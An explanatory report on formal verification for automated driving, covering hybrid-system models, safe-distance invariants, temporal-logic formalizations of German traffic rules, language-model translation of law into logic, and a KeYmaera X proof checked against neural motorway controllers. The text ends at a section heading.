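# Formally verified links between symbolic driving plans and vehicle control

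## Background: driving decisions, continuous control and proof

An automated vehicle makes discrete decisions, choosing among a few named options such as yielding, changing lane or pulling over. It also controls its motion continuously, for example by adjusting its braking force many times a second. Engineers can write the decisions in symbols, which are words and formulas with fixed meanings. Neural networks, which are trained on data, handle most of the perception and a growing share of the planning. Research on formally verified links between symbolic decisions and continuous control tries to prove mathematically that the vehicle's motion follows its symbolic decisions.

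The proofs come from formal methods, a field of computer science that began with checking digital circuits and computer programs (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023, *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*). A car is harder to verify than a circuit because it has mass, it rolls on a surface whose grip varies, and its software gets all its information through sensors.

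### From camera image to brake command

Suppose a car is driving along a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when another car, doing 20 m/s, joins from a slip road and moves in front of it. The first car should yield. It is called the *ego vehicle*, the usual name for the vehicle whose decisions and control are under study.

The standard software for this is a chain of four modules: perception, prediction, planning and control (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *NeuroStrata*). Perception takes in camera images, usually together with radar and lidar (ranging by laser), and produces a list of objects, including the merging car, with their positions and speeds. Prediction extends the list a few seconds into the future, and here it puts the merging car in the ego vehicle's lane. Both modules usually use neural networks.

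The first symbols are *predicates*, statements about the scene that are true or false in each physical state. The two that matter here are "a car is merging ahead" and "the gap to it is smaller than the safe distance". Given the list of objects, one line of arithmetic determines whether the second is true.

Planning often has two levels. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a behaviour planner that selects a *manoeuvre*, meaning a named driving action, and a motion planner below it that computes the precise trajectory. The behaviour planner is traditionally the most symbolic part of the vehicle. It can be a finite-state machine, with a handful of states such as lane-keeping, turning and yielding, and conditions for switching between them. When the condition for yielding is true, the machine switches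 to that state. The motion planner then produces a list of positions and speeds that carries out the manoeuvre, for example by slowing from 25 to 18 m/s over four seconds. Some planners compute this list by numerical optimisation and others by running a neural network. The controller then compares the planned speed with the measured speed and sets the brakes. It is commonly a conventional feedback law, though some controllers include learned components.

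In some recent designs, learned components cover more of this chain, and symbols have partly moved from making driving decisions to checking them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network fuses the sensor data and another predicts what other road users will do and generates the ego vehicle's trajectory, so learned parts cover nearly everything between the camera and the controller. Waymo also has its model produce explicit objects, attributes and road elements alongside the learned internal numbers, partly so that a separate layer can validate each trajectory. NVIDIA takes a similar precaution in its DRIVE AV software, which pairs an end-to-end network with a safety-certified perception and planning stack.

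### Grounding

*Grounding* is the link that ensures a symbol such as "merging" is true of the road and a decision such as "yield" produces the right motion. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a "symbolic–physical gap": software must abstract sensor readings into symbols, derive a decision from them and translate that decision into physical control, and it can lose information at each boundary. For a driving system, closing this gap means meeting three obligations.

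Predicates derived from sensor data must be true of the actual road. If the software classifies a gap as safe, the gap must be safe. A false "far enough" is worse than a false "too close", because it may cause a collision, not just a short delay. A wrong predicate has the same format as a right one, so downstream reasoning uses it as if it were true. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues want a perception module to pass on its uncertainty along with the label, and to be able to output "unknown".

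The formula must capture the intended rule. Suppose the rule is that the ego vehicle must not force the merging driver to brake, but an engineer writes it down as "the two cars never touch". The ego vehicle could then accelerate and shut the other car out, forcing its driver to brake, and still be proved to satisfy the formula.

The car's actual motion must lie in the set of motions that the manoeuvre allows. "Yield" permits many trajectories, for instance every one in which the ego vehicle stays at least a safe distance behind the merging car. Even if the planned trajectory is well inside the set, the car may still leave the set because the brakes respond late or the road is wet.

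A network can learn to obey a rule while learning the wrong meanings for the rule's symbols. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving network that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If it is trained only on whether the car stopped correctly, it may come to represent pedestrians as red lights, because both lead to the same decision. Tests of stopping would not reveal this fault in the predicates, but an emergency vehicle that reused the learned concepts might fail to stop for pedestrians, because it is allowed to cross red lights.

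### Jumps, flows and the plant model

Proving anything about the merging case requires a mathematical model that contains both the decision and the motion. A *hybrid system* combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2015) describes its behaviour as a mixture of jumps and flows. The standard formal version, the hybrid automaton, has a finite number of modes. In each mode, differential equations govern how the variables flow. Guards are conditions that determine when the system may jump to another mode, and a jump may also reset variables.

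Their textbook example is a bouncing ball. Its height h and velocity u follow h′ = u and u′ = −g, where the prime means rate of change and g is gravity. When h reaches 0 on the way down, the velocity jumps from u to −k·u, where k is the fraction of speed the ball keeps after the bounce. A braking car has the same structure. Its speed v follows v′ = −b, where b is the braking in m/s², until v reaches 0. If that equation still applied at standstill, the car would start to roll backwards, so the model has to jump to a mode in which v′ = 0. Adding a cruising mode, and a guard that switches to braking when the gap gets too small, brings the decision to yield into the model.

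The *plant model* is the set of equations that a proof assumes for how the vehicles move ("plant" is control engineers' word for the physical thing under control). Every plant model is a simplification, and some have odd consequences. In the bouncing-ball model with k below 1, the ball makes infinitely many bounces in a finite time, which no real ball does. A theorem about a plant model applies to real vehicles only to the extent that they move as its equations describe.

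### "Always", "eventually" and the content of a safety proof

Driving requirements usually concern a whole stretch of time, and temporal logic is the standard language for stating them. The operator □ means "always", so □(v < v_max) is true of a drive if the ego vehicle's speed v is below the limit v_max at every moment. The operator ◇ means "eventually", so ◇(at destination) is true if the vehicle is at its destination at some moment.

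Mehdipour and colleagues use "safety specification" as a technical term for any formula which requires that an undesired outcome never happen. "Stay in lane at all times" is therefore a safety specification, even though changing lane is acceptable driving. A single moment of speeding is enough to refute a formula that says the car must always obey the speed limit, whereas no finite stretch of driving refutes a bare "eventually", because the car might still arrive. Practical requirements therefore tend to add a deadline. A requirement needs both kinds of formula, because a car that never leaves the garage satisfies "always no collision" without reaching its destination.

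A safety proof establishes an "always" formula for a whole class of drives at once:

*for every starting state in a set A, for every disturbance in a set D, and for every time t ≥ 0, the vehicles do not touch.*

A disturbance is anything that the ego vehicle does not choose, such as braking by the driver ahead, or sensor noise if the model includes it. Disturbances can combine in infinitely many ways, so checking each combination is impossible. Proofs usually rely instead on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. If the invariant also rules out a collision, the proof is complete.

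Testing gives a different kind of evidence from proof. Zheng and colleagues write that verification reasons about spaces of behaviour that may be infinite, while testing covers a finite set of runs. That set can be very large, as in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In December 2025, at well over 100 million miles, Waymo reported more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This result measures how often things go wrong on real roads, with real brakes and sensors. A proof gives no such rate. It rules out every collision inside the model, including in situations that never arose in 200 million miles of driving, but it doesn't cover collisions whose causes the model leaves out.

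### The stopping distance, worked through

The simplest useful example is the condition under which the predicate "the gap is safe" holds. The ego vehicle travels at speed v, needs a reaction time t before its brakes act, and can then brake at a rate of at least b. The car ahead travels at speed w and can brake at a rate of at most c.

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). The ego vehicle first travels v·t during the reaction time and comes to rest after v·t + v²/(2b). The car ahead, braking as hard as it can, comes to rest after w²/(2c). The ego vehicle therefore stops short of the other car if the gap at the start is larger than

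v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + v·t.

In the merging case, if v = 25 m/s, w = 20 m/s, b = 6 m/s², c = 8 m/s² and t = 0.5 s, the required gap is 52.1 − 25 + 12.5, or about 39.6 m.

This compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. The cars might in principle touch earlier, while both are still moving, and end up (on paper) in the right order again. When the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle, so that c ≥ b, this cannot happen, and the reason makes a good small specimen of an invariant proof. Write d for the current gap and define the margin

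m = d − v²/(2b) + w²/(2c),

which is the gap that would remain if both cars braked fully from this moment until they stood still. While both do so, m is constant: the gap changes at the rate w − v, the second term contributes +v and the third −w, and the sum is zero. If the driver ahead brakes more gently than c, or accelerates, m can only grow. During the reaction time, when the ego vehicle rolls on at speed v, m shrinks, but by no more than v·t in total. So if the gap at the start exceeds the formula above, m begins above v·t and stays above zero for ever. That is the invariant.

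The last step is to show that a positive margin rules out contact. Suppose the gap shrank to zero at some moment. With d = 0 and m > 0, w²/(2c) must be larger than v²/(2b), and since c ≥ b, w must be larger than v. But then the car ahead is pulling away and the gap is growing, so it cannot have just shrunk to zero. The argument holds however the driver ahead accelerates or brakes, as long as the braking never exceeds c.

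The last step fails if the ego vehicle has the better brakes. For example, an ego vehicle that is travelling at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² with no reaction time would stop after 39 m. A car two metres ahead, travelling at 20 m/s and able to brake at only 4 m/s², would stop after 50 m. Comparing stopping points would therefore accept any gap, but these cars collide after half a second. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, derived the exact conditions for such a collision and checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. With zero reaction time, it requires that the ego vehicle be faster, brake harder and stop sooner, and that the gap be no larger than (v − w)²/(2(b − c)), which is 3.1 m in the example. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found the same flaw in the following-distance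 rule of responsibility-sensitive safety, a published set of driving rules with proofs, and added a correction. Their version also allows for the ego vehicle accelerating during the reaction time, and reduces to the formula above when that acceleration is zero.

The theorem guarantees safety only if the four or five numbers that go into it are correct. Koopman and colleagues list factors that can make them wrong: tyre friction, the slope and curvature of the road, brakes that are hot, wet or worn, and a car ahead whose owner has upgraded its brakes. If overheating halves the ego vehicle's braking from 6 to 3 m/s², the required gap in the merging case increases from 39.6 m to 91.7 m. Always assuming the worst case is impractical, because few people would want to use a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill. Sensor errors matter as much as brake problems. A true gap of 37 m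 is shorter than the required 39.6 m, but a range estimate that is ten per cent too long gives 40.7 m, so the predicate "the gap is safe" is evaluated as true when it is false.

### Why no program can do all the checking

Someone had to think of the margin m. Whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given set of bad states is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for all hybrid automata.

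Krishna and Trivedi prove a result of this kind by simulating a counter machine with a hybrid automaton. A counter machine is a very simple computer with two counters that hold whole numbers and instructions for adding one, subtracting one if the counter is above zero, and halting. By a classical result, no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt. In the automaton, a real-valued variable with the value 1/2ⁿ represents a counter at n, so adding one to the counter means halving the variable. The automaton does this with several clocks, one of which runs at double speed. It reaches a mode labelled HALT exactly when the counter machine halts, so a program that could decide "eventually HALT" for every hybrid automaton would also solve the halting problem for counter machines, which is impossible. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid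 automata?*, showed that even a timed automaton, in which every variable is a clock running at the same rate, becomes undecidable when a single stopwatch is added.

None of this prevents a proof about a particular car, but a person may have to supply the idea, or the software may have to answer a weaker question. For linear hybrid automata, a restricted class, *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) notes that the general safety question is undecidable, while checking a proposed invariant and checking reachability within a bound are both decidable. In much practical work, either an engineer proposes the invariant and the machine checks it, or the machine computes where the vehicles could be over only the next few seconds.

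The counter construction may also be unrealistic for driving, because it depends on telling 1/2⁶⁰ from 1/2⁶¹, which differ by less than a billionth of a billionth. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) focuses on robust properties, roughly those that survive small perturbations. It uses a variant of differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical motion, and shows that the logic's proof rules are complete for robust reachability. This means that whenever a system can robustly reach a given condition, a proof that it can do so exists. That proof must still be found, and it doesn't establish safety, which requires showing that the system can never reach an unsafe condition.

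### Three ways of combining networks and symbols

Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning are commonly called *neuro-symbolic*. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) describes the field as the integration of learning and reasoning, and notes that people use the word for many different arrangements. The computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six. In one, a symbolic problem solver uses a network for guidance, as in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In another, the rules are part of the network's training objective. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes all six and notes that several other classifications have appeared since, none of them universally accepted. For driving, it is more useful to divide systems more coarsely, by where the symbols sit in relation to the final motion.

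A neural network can propose actions while a symbolic component checks them. Waymo's validation layer acts as a backstop of this kind, checking each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. However, Waymo calls the layer itself "AI-based", so it does not provide a formal proof. The agenda of Zheng and colleagues includes a stricter version, the Simplex architecture. A learned controller drives for as long as a *runtime monitor* finds that the conditions of the safety argument hold, and a small verified controller takes over when they fail. A *shield* intervenes less, restricting the learned controller to actions known to be safe. These designs are attractive because nobody needs to verify the large network. But the checker usually gets its predicates from perception, and Marra and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the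 environment.

A planner may use symbolic rules to choose a manoeuvre and a neural network to execute it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) uses the logic solver Clingo to make a definite decision from the rules, and this decision then guides a neural network that generates the trajectory. The choice of manoeuvre is as strict as the rules, but whether the trajectory follows it faithfully depends on the network's training, unless something checks the output.

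Symbols can also be used only during training. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, recorded how conventional rule-based planners evaluated safety constraints and searched through candidate manoeuvres, then trained a driving network on these records and the resulting trajectories. On their simulator benchmark with three cameras, the detailed reasoning records cut the average trajectory error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26. This gain in accuracy comes with no guarantee. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it, because a network trained with rewards and penalties can still trade a rule off against something else. Rewards and penalties do not by themselves ensure that the network will follow the rule on the next input.

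## Writing traffic law as formulas: the German road rules

Proofs and runtime monitors work on formulas, but traffic law is written in ordinary language, much of it vague. Courts need some vagueness because they have to judge accidents for which there is little evidence. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so it could check far more precise rules if someone wrote them.

According to Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll in *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019), Rizaldi and Althoff were the first to express in logic rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national codes. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues extended the work to German rules in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich then formalized nine motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate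 Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) and five junction rules in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022).

### From the statute to a formula

The Munich group first collects the legal sources on a point: the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention, court decisions and legal commentaries. It restates them as one concrete sentence in ordinary language, including the situation in which the rule applies, so that lawyers can check it. It then defines the predicates the sentence needs and combines them into a temporal-logic formula.

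The motorway rule on entering vehicles shows how far these steps can lead from the statute. Its main source is § 1(2) StVO, a general duty not to endanger other people or obstruct them more than necessary, which mentions neither ramps nor lanes. With the help of a commentary, the group turned this into a concrete sentence: the ego vehicle may not move into the rightmost lane of the main carriageway if another vehicle in front is about to enter from the access ramp. With shortened predicate names, and with o for the other vehicle, the formula is

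□( main(ego) ∧ ahead(o, ego) ∧ ramp(o) ∧ ◇main(o) ⇒ ¬( ¬right(ego) ∧ ◇right(ego) ) )

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". The predicates refer to a map that divides the road into short segments called lanelets, each with a type such as "main carriageway" or "access ramp".

- main(k) is true if the outline of vehicle k overlaps a main-carriageway lanelet.
- ramp(k) is true if its outline overlaps an access-ramp lanelet.
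- ahead(o, ego) is true if the rear bumper of o is further along the road than the front bumper of the ego vehicle.
- right(k) is true if k overlaps a main-carriageway lanelet whose right-hand neighbour is not main carriageway.

All four depend only on positions. If the ego vehicle is in the middle lane, 30 m behind a car on the ramp, and drifts into the right lane as that car joins, the left side of the arrow is true and the right side is false, so the ego vehicle breaks the rule.

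The formula differs slightly from the sentence because "about to enter" has become ◇main(o), which is true if the other car enters at any later moment in the recording. ◇right(ego) has no deadline either. If the ego vehicle stays in the middle lane while the car joins, then moves to the right a full minute later, it still violates the formula, because while the other car was on the ramp the ego vehicle was outside the right lane and would later be in it. This hardly matters in recordings that last several seconds, but on a long drive it would forbid ordinary lane changes. A time limit on each ◇ would fix this, and the group's language, metric temporal logic, permits one. Because ◇ also refers to the future, a moving vehicle has to predict whether the other car will join, while software that analyses a finished recording can look it up.

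In the merging case from the background section, the ego vehicle is already in the right lane and satisfies this formula as long as it stays there. The relevant rule is the one on safe distance, which gives the ego vehicle three seconds from the start of the other car's cut-in to restore the gap.

Formalizations also differ in how much each predicate covers. Esterle and colleagues point out that the 2017 formalization of the German rules treats "overtaking" as a single predicate, so something outside the logic has to determine whether a car is overtaking. Their version divides the space around each road user into in front, behind, left and right, and describes overtaking as a sequence of those positions. This makes the predicates easier to ground but the formulas longer.

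### Numbers for vague words

The StVO requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop even if the car ahead brakes suddenly. The predicate for this rule uses the stopping-distance formula from the background section, with speeds from the recording and three chosen constants: the ego vehicle brakes at up to 10 m/s², other vehicles brake at up to 10.5 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. For an ego vehicle at 25 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, the required gap is then 19.7 m. With the more cautious constants in the background section, which reflect another interpretation of the same paragraph of law, the gap for these two cars was 39.6 m.

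Drivers must also not brake abruptly without reason. Under the Munich group's concrete rule, braking is abrupt if it exceeds 2 m/s² when there is no car ahead. When the ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance, it may brake at most 2 m/s² harder than that car.

"Endanger" was harder to define. The priority rule for junctions forbids the ego vehicle to enter if it would endanger a vehicle with right of way. Right of way depends on priority values assigned from a table of traffic signs. For example, a car going straight on along a priority road has the value 5, and one at a give-way sign has 2. Maierhofer and colleagues define endangering using a conflict area, the part of the junction where the two paths cross. While the ego vehicle is in this area, the other vehicle must not be braking at 1 m/s² or more within 15 m behind the ego vehicle's rear, and must not reach the area within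 the next second. If the other vehicle is in the area, the ego vehicle must not be there within the next half second. Because the braking condition depends on a fixed threshold and not on the cause of the braking, a driver who has to brake at 0.9 m/s² is not counted as endangered, even though one who brakes at 1.1 m/s² for an unrelated reason is.

The law sets a few of the numbers, such as the 80 km/h limit for lorries, and the researchers chose the rest. Both papers list their constants as "user-defined parameters". Lawyers at the University of Würzburg advised on the junction rules, but no court or ministry has approved the 15 m or the half second.

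### How human drivers scored

Maierhofer and colleagues ran the motorway formulas on more than 2,500 vehicle trajectories, each several seconds long. Most came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contain no access ramps, so the group tested the rule about entering vehicles only in a separate scenario.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
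| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| Not impeding traffic flow | 99.79% |
| No stopping | 100% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| No U-turns or reversing | 100% |
| Emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these together | 36.56% |

Nearly two thirds of the vehicles (63.4 per cent) broke at least one rule, typically by following too closely or driving too fast. The violation rates of the separate rules add up to 65.3 per cent, so at most about 2 per cent of vehicles can have broken two or more.

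Although 37 per cent of drivers fail the distance formula, it is lenient for two cars that are both travelling at 30 m/s. It requires a gap of only 11.1 m, and very few people could stop in time from there, because human reactions take much longer than 0.3 seconds. The formula is much stricter when a fast car approaches a slow one. A driver at 33 m/s behind a lorry at 22 m/s needs 41.3 m, and breaks the rule by pulling out to overtake at 35 m, because the formula ignores the intention to change lane. Some of the violations are probably dangerous tailgating and others ordinary overtaking, but the published rates do not separate them. Because it is an "always" formula, it also treats a momentary shortfall the same as a persistent one.

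The law requires drivers to stop and give way at a stop sign. The formula is stricter, requiring them to stand still for three seconds within one metre of the line. On recordings of two German junctions from the inD dataset, about 90 per cent of vehicles satisfied the formula, but most of them never met a stop sign, so the rate among those that did must have been much lower. Many rolled through slowly, which is illegal, and some stopped on the line or just after it. A driver who stopped properly for two seconds would also have failed, even though that is legal. Almost all vehicles kept the priority rule. In simulated traffic with traffic lights, about 18 per cent broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

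Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, in *No More Traffic Tickets*, hold that an automated vehicle's compliance can be fully controlled unless other road users break the rules. Such violations are common in some places. In *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings of Chinese junctions, the red-light running rate is 18.06 per cent for motor vehicles at one junction in Chongqing and 41.71 per cent for non-motorised vehicles in Tianjin.

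### Measuring the margin

A pass/fail result is the same for a car that rolls over the stop line at walking pace and one that crosses it at 50 km/h. Signal temporal logic, a relative of metric temporal logic, can express the difference with a *robustness value*, a number that is positive if a trajectory keeps a rule and negative if it breaks it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) explains how to compute it. Each predicate has the form "some quantity is at least zero", and in the simplest version that quantity is the robustness value. For the safe-distance rule, it can be the actual gap minus the required gap. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" takes the largest.

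If the required gap is 39.6 m and the actual gap is 45 m, the margin is +5.4 m. If the margin then falls to +1.2 m and to −0.6 m before it recovers, the value of "always keep the safe distance" for the whole drive is the minimum margin, −0.6 m. A planner can use this value to choose between two trajectories that both break the rule, which a pass/fail result would not allow.

The minimum also does not reflect how long a violation lasts. Being 0.6 m too close for an instant gives the same value as being 0.6 m too close for a minute, so Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration. Mixing units is another problem, because a formula that joins a distance rule and a speed rule with "and" takes the smaller of a value in metres and a value in metres per second, and the result depends on how the two are scaled.

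### When rules conflict

Sometimes a vehicle cannot keep every rule. A broken-down car may block a lane bordered by a solid line, or the duty to keep a safe distance may conflict with the duty not to brake hard. There are soon too many combinations to write an exception for each, so many planners instead give each rule a weight and minimise the weighted sum of violations. Halder and colleagues object that good weights vary with the situation and are laborious to tune. With a badly chosen weight, enough progress along the route could outweigh a collision.

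A *lexicographic* order avoids this by comparing trajectories on the most important rule first and moving to the next rule only if they tie. In Halder and colleagues' example, the ego vehicle has to pass a broken-down car. Avoiding a collision ranks highest, and returning to the lane afterwards ranks above making progress. The trajectory that makes the most progress never returns to the lane, so the planner chooses a slightly slower one that does.

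If this order is applied strictly, a trajectory that does a millimetre better on a higher rule wins, however badly it violates the lower ones. Halder and colleagues round the violations to discrete levels, so tiny differences count as ties. They then combine the levels into a single number that an ordinary optimiser can minimise. The most important rule takes the leading digits. If the levels run from 0 to 9, a trajectory with violations 0, 3 and 7 scores 037 and beats one with 0, 4 and 0, which scores 040.

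A complete order requires somebody to rank every pair of rules. *Rulebooks*, a framework that Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, drops this requirement. In a rulebook, one rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or two rules can be left unranked relative to each other. For example, protecting pedestrians might rank above both staying in lane and not blocking traffic, with no ranking between those two. This reflects more accurately what people have agreed on, but it can leave the planner with several trajectories, none better than the others, and no instruction for choosing among them. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow such prioritised rules.

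### Translation by language models

Writing these formulas by hand requires knowledge of both law and logic, so researchers have tried using language models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports 72.91 per cent accuracy in metric temporal logic for TR2MTL, a system that prompts GPT-4 to reason step by step.

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used a harder set of 20 rules, which German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. They had GPT-4.1 translate the rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. With 19 worked examples in its prompt, the model got 12 of the 20 right. With the rules rewritten in a controlled form of English, it got 11. It got 15 (75 per cent) without any examples when prompted to identify who must do what,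 describe the road scene, and only then write the logic. That is a lead of only three rules over the next best method, on a small test set.

One translation mistakenly turned a lane for traffic going straight on or turning left into a lane for traffic doing both. Another rule forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and all three methods failed to connect the narrow lane with the prohibition. The model tended to turn rules about change over time, such as waiting until a light turns green, into fixed prohibitions, partly because Prolog has no temporal operators. It also did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. It translated vague terms into predicates such as "safe distance" without giving them a number.

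GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of the logical errors. But where the law gives no numerical threshold, even a better model could only propose one.

In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the simpler task of listing in plain language what a vehicle must and must not do in a given scene under Chinese law. Without further training, the model tended to match on keywords. For example, it linked provisions that mention traffic lights to junctions, even where the text makes no such link. Jian and colleagues trained it to match both laws and scenes to a fixed catalogue of 227 road features. It then scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 to 0.39 for the other methods. However, the score measures shared words, so an answer that wrongly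 omits "not" can still score close to 1.

They also used their method to monitor 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition, and experts confirmed the results. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, and 85 per cent crossed lane markings illegally. The organisers had built the scenarios to provoke violations, so these are not rates for everyday driving.

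### Checking a formula against the law

Software can check whether a set of formulas is consistent, meaning that at least one possible drive satisfies all of them, but it cannot prove that a formula matches the intent of the law. Such a proof would need the intent written as a second formula, which would itself have to be shown to match the intent.

The motorway paper, for example, prints its definition of unnecessary braking as an if-then statement, "if the vehicle is braking, then one of the listed kinds of abrupt braking is present". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A car cruising at constant speed is not braking, so by the printed definition it is braking unnecessarily. A consistency check would not catch this error, because a car that brakes at every moment can satisfy the rule. The 95 per cent of vehicles that passed cannot all have been braking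 throughout, so the group's software must have used a different definition from the printed one.

Legal review might not catch the mistake either, because lawyers check the concrete sentence from the second step, which is correct for unnecessary braking. The error arose later, when that sentence was turned into a predicate. Having lawyers read the formulas too may not help much, since Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret them.

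A single test scenario with a cruising car would expose the mistake. For the junction rules, Maierhofer and colleagues built such scenarios by hand for every formula, because recorded traffic may lack the situations that matter. In one, a car from the right fails to give way at a junction with priority signs while another car waits correctly, and the formula must flag only the first car. The 100 per cent rows in the motorway table are a weaker test. Nobody in the recordings reversed or made a U-turn, so these rows show only that the formula raises no false alarms.

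Court decisions can provide test cases with answers that don't come from the engineers. An engineer could encode the facts of a case as a scenario and compare the formula's result with the judgment. The Munich group used rulings mainly as sources for writing the rules. The traffic-light rule, for example, cites several, including some by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Such tests can cover only situations that have come before a court, and almost all of those so far have involved human drivers.

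## A neural highway controller checked against a proof

The rule "never hit the other car" is much easier to turn into a formula than most traffic law, so a study of it can concentrate on how the cars move. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a collision-avoidance theorem for motorway driving and checks two neural networks against it. The task came from a case study for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. The case study supplied a written specification and a simulator called highway-env, where networks learn to drive by trial and error. Both networks failed the check, although one had completed 1,000 test drives without a crash.

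### Differential dynamic logic and a toy car

Prebet and colleagues wrote their proof in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that control physical motion. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL that checks every step of a proof and finds many of the routine steps automatically.

A dL program mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations and can leave choices open. The instruction v := * gives v any value, and the test ?(condition) discards every run in which the condition is false. The formula [program] φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program.

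Their introductory example is a deliberately unrealistic car. It is at position p on a line, must keep p above 0 (as if there were a wall at 0), and can change its velocity v instantly. Its controller runs at least once every T seconds. The program repeats two steps:

- control: v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)
- motion: t := 0; then p′ = v and t′ = 1, for as long as t ≤ T

The control step allows any velocity that would not take the car to the wall within T seconds. If p is 10 m and T is 0.5 s, that means any velocity above −20 m/s. The theorem is

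T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(control; motion)*] p > 0

where the arrow means "if … then" and the star means "repeat any number of times".

The proof is by induction. Suppose p is positive at the start of a round. After s seconds, with s no larger than T, the car is at p + s·v. If v is zero or positive, this is at least p. If v is negative, the car gets no closer to the wall than p + T·v, which the test ensures is positive. In both cases p is still positive when the next round starts, so the same argument applies to every later round and the theorem covers trips of any length.

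The control step is an example of a *control envelope*, the set of control actions proved safe in each state. A single proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, however the controller chooses its actions.

### The motorway model

The real model has an ego car and one other car, of equal length, on a single straight lane. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed V. The other car can change its acceleration at any moment, to any value between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration. The ego car makes a decision at least every T seconds, not necessarily at regular intervals. Its braking strength may vary but never falls below a known minimum.

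When the other car is ahead, the proof uses the margin from the background section, which is the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a standstill. In the specification, the hardest braking of the car ahead, c, is at least as large as the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking, b. A positive margin therefore rules out contact.

The envelope must also ensure that an action chosen now leaves enough room to brake at the next decision. If the ego vehicle drives at speed v and accelerates at a for T seconds, it covers v·T + a·T²/2 and ends up faster, which lengthens its stopping distance. Behind a car at speed w, it therefore needs a gap larger than

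v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + (1 + a/b)·(v·T + a·T²/2).

This has the same form as the following-distance rule of responsibility-sensitive safety. In the merging case, with the same speeds and braking rates as before and T = 0.5 s, the envelope allows these actions:

| Action | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brake now | 27.1 m |
| Hold speed | 39.6 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 44.1 m |

Below 27.1 m, even immediate braking at the guaranteed minimum might not prevent a collision, so the theorem assumes that the drive starts with more room than that. If a chosen acceleration fails its condition, the ego vehicle brakes instead. One braking command is enough on a single lane, whereas other systems compute a whole fail-safe trajectory in advance, ending in a state where the vehicle can safely stay.

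When the other car is behind, the ego vehicle avoids a collision by accelerating. The proof is nearly a mirror image of the one for a car ahead. To an observer moving at the top speed V, both cars appear to roll backwards and stop when they reach V, so the argument about stopping positions still works. It also covers a driver behind who accelerates as hard as possible towards the ego vehicle, provided the initial gap is large enough and that driver never exceeds V.

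The theorem covers one other car, either ahead or behind. With cars both ahead and behind, the two escape maneuvers could conflict, because braking reduces the gap behind and accelerating reduces the gap ahead.

The proof for a car ahead has about 21,000 elementary steps, and KeYmaera X checks it in about 15 seconds. The proof depends on an invariant that generalises the gap condition above by replacing T with the time left until the next decision.

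### From the envelope to a condition on numbers
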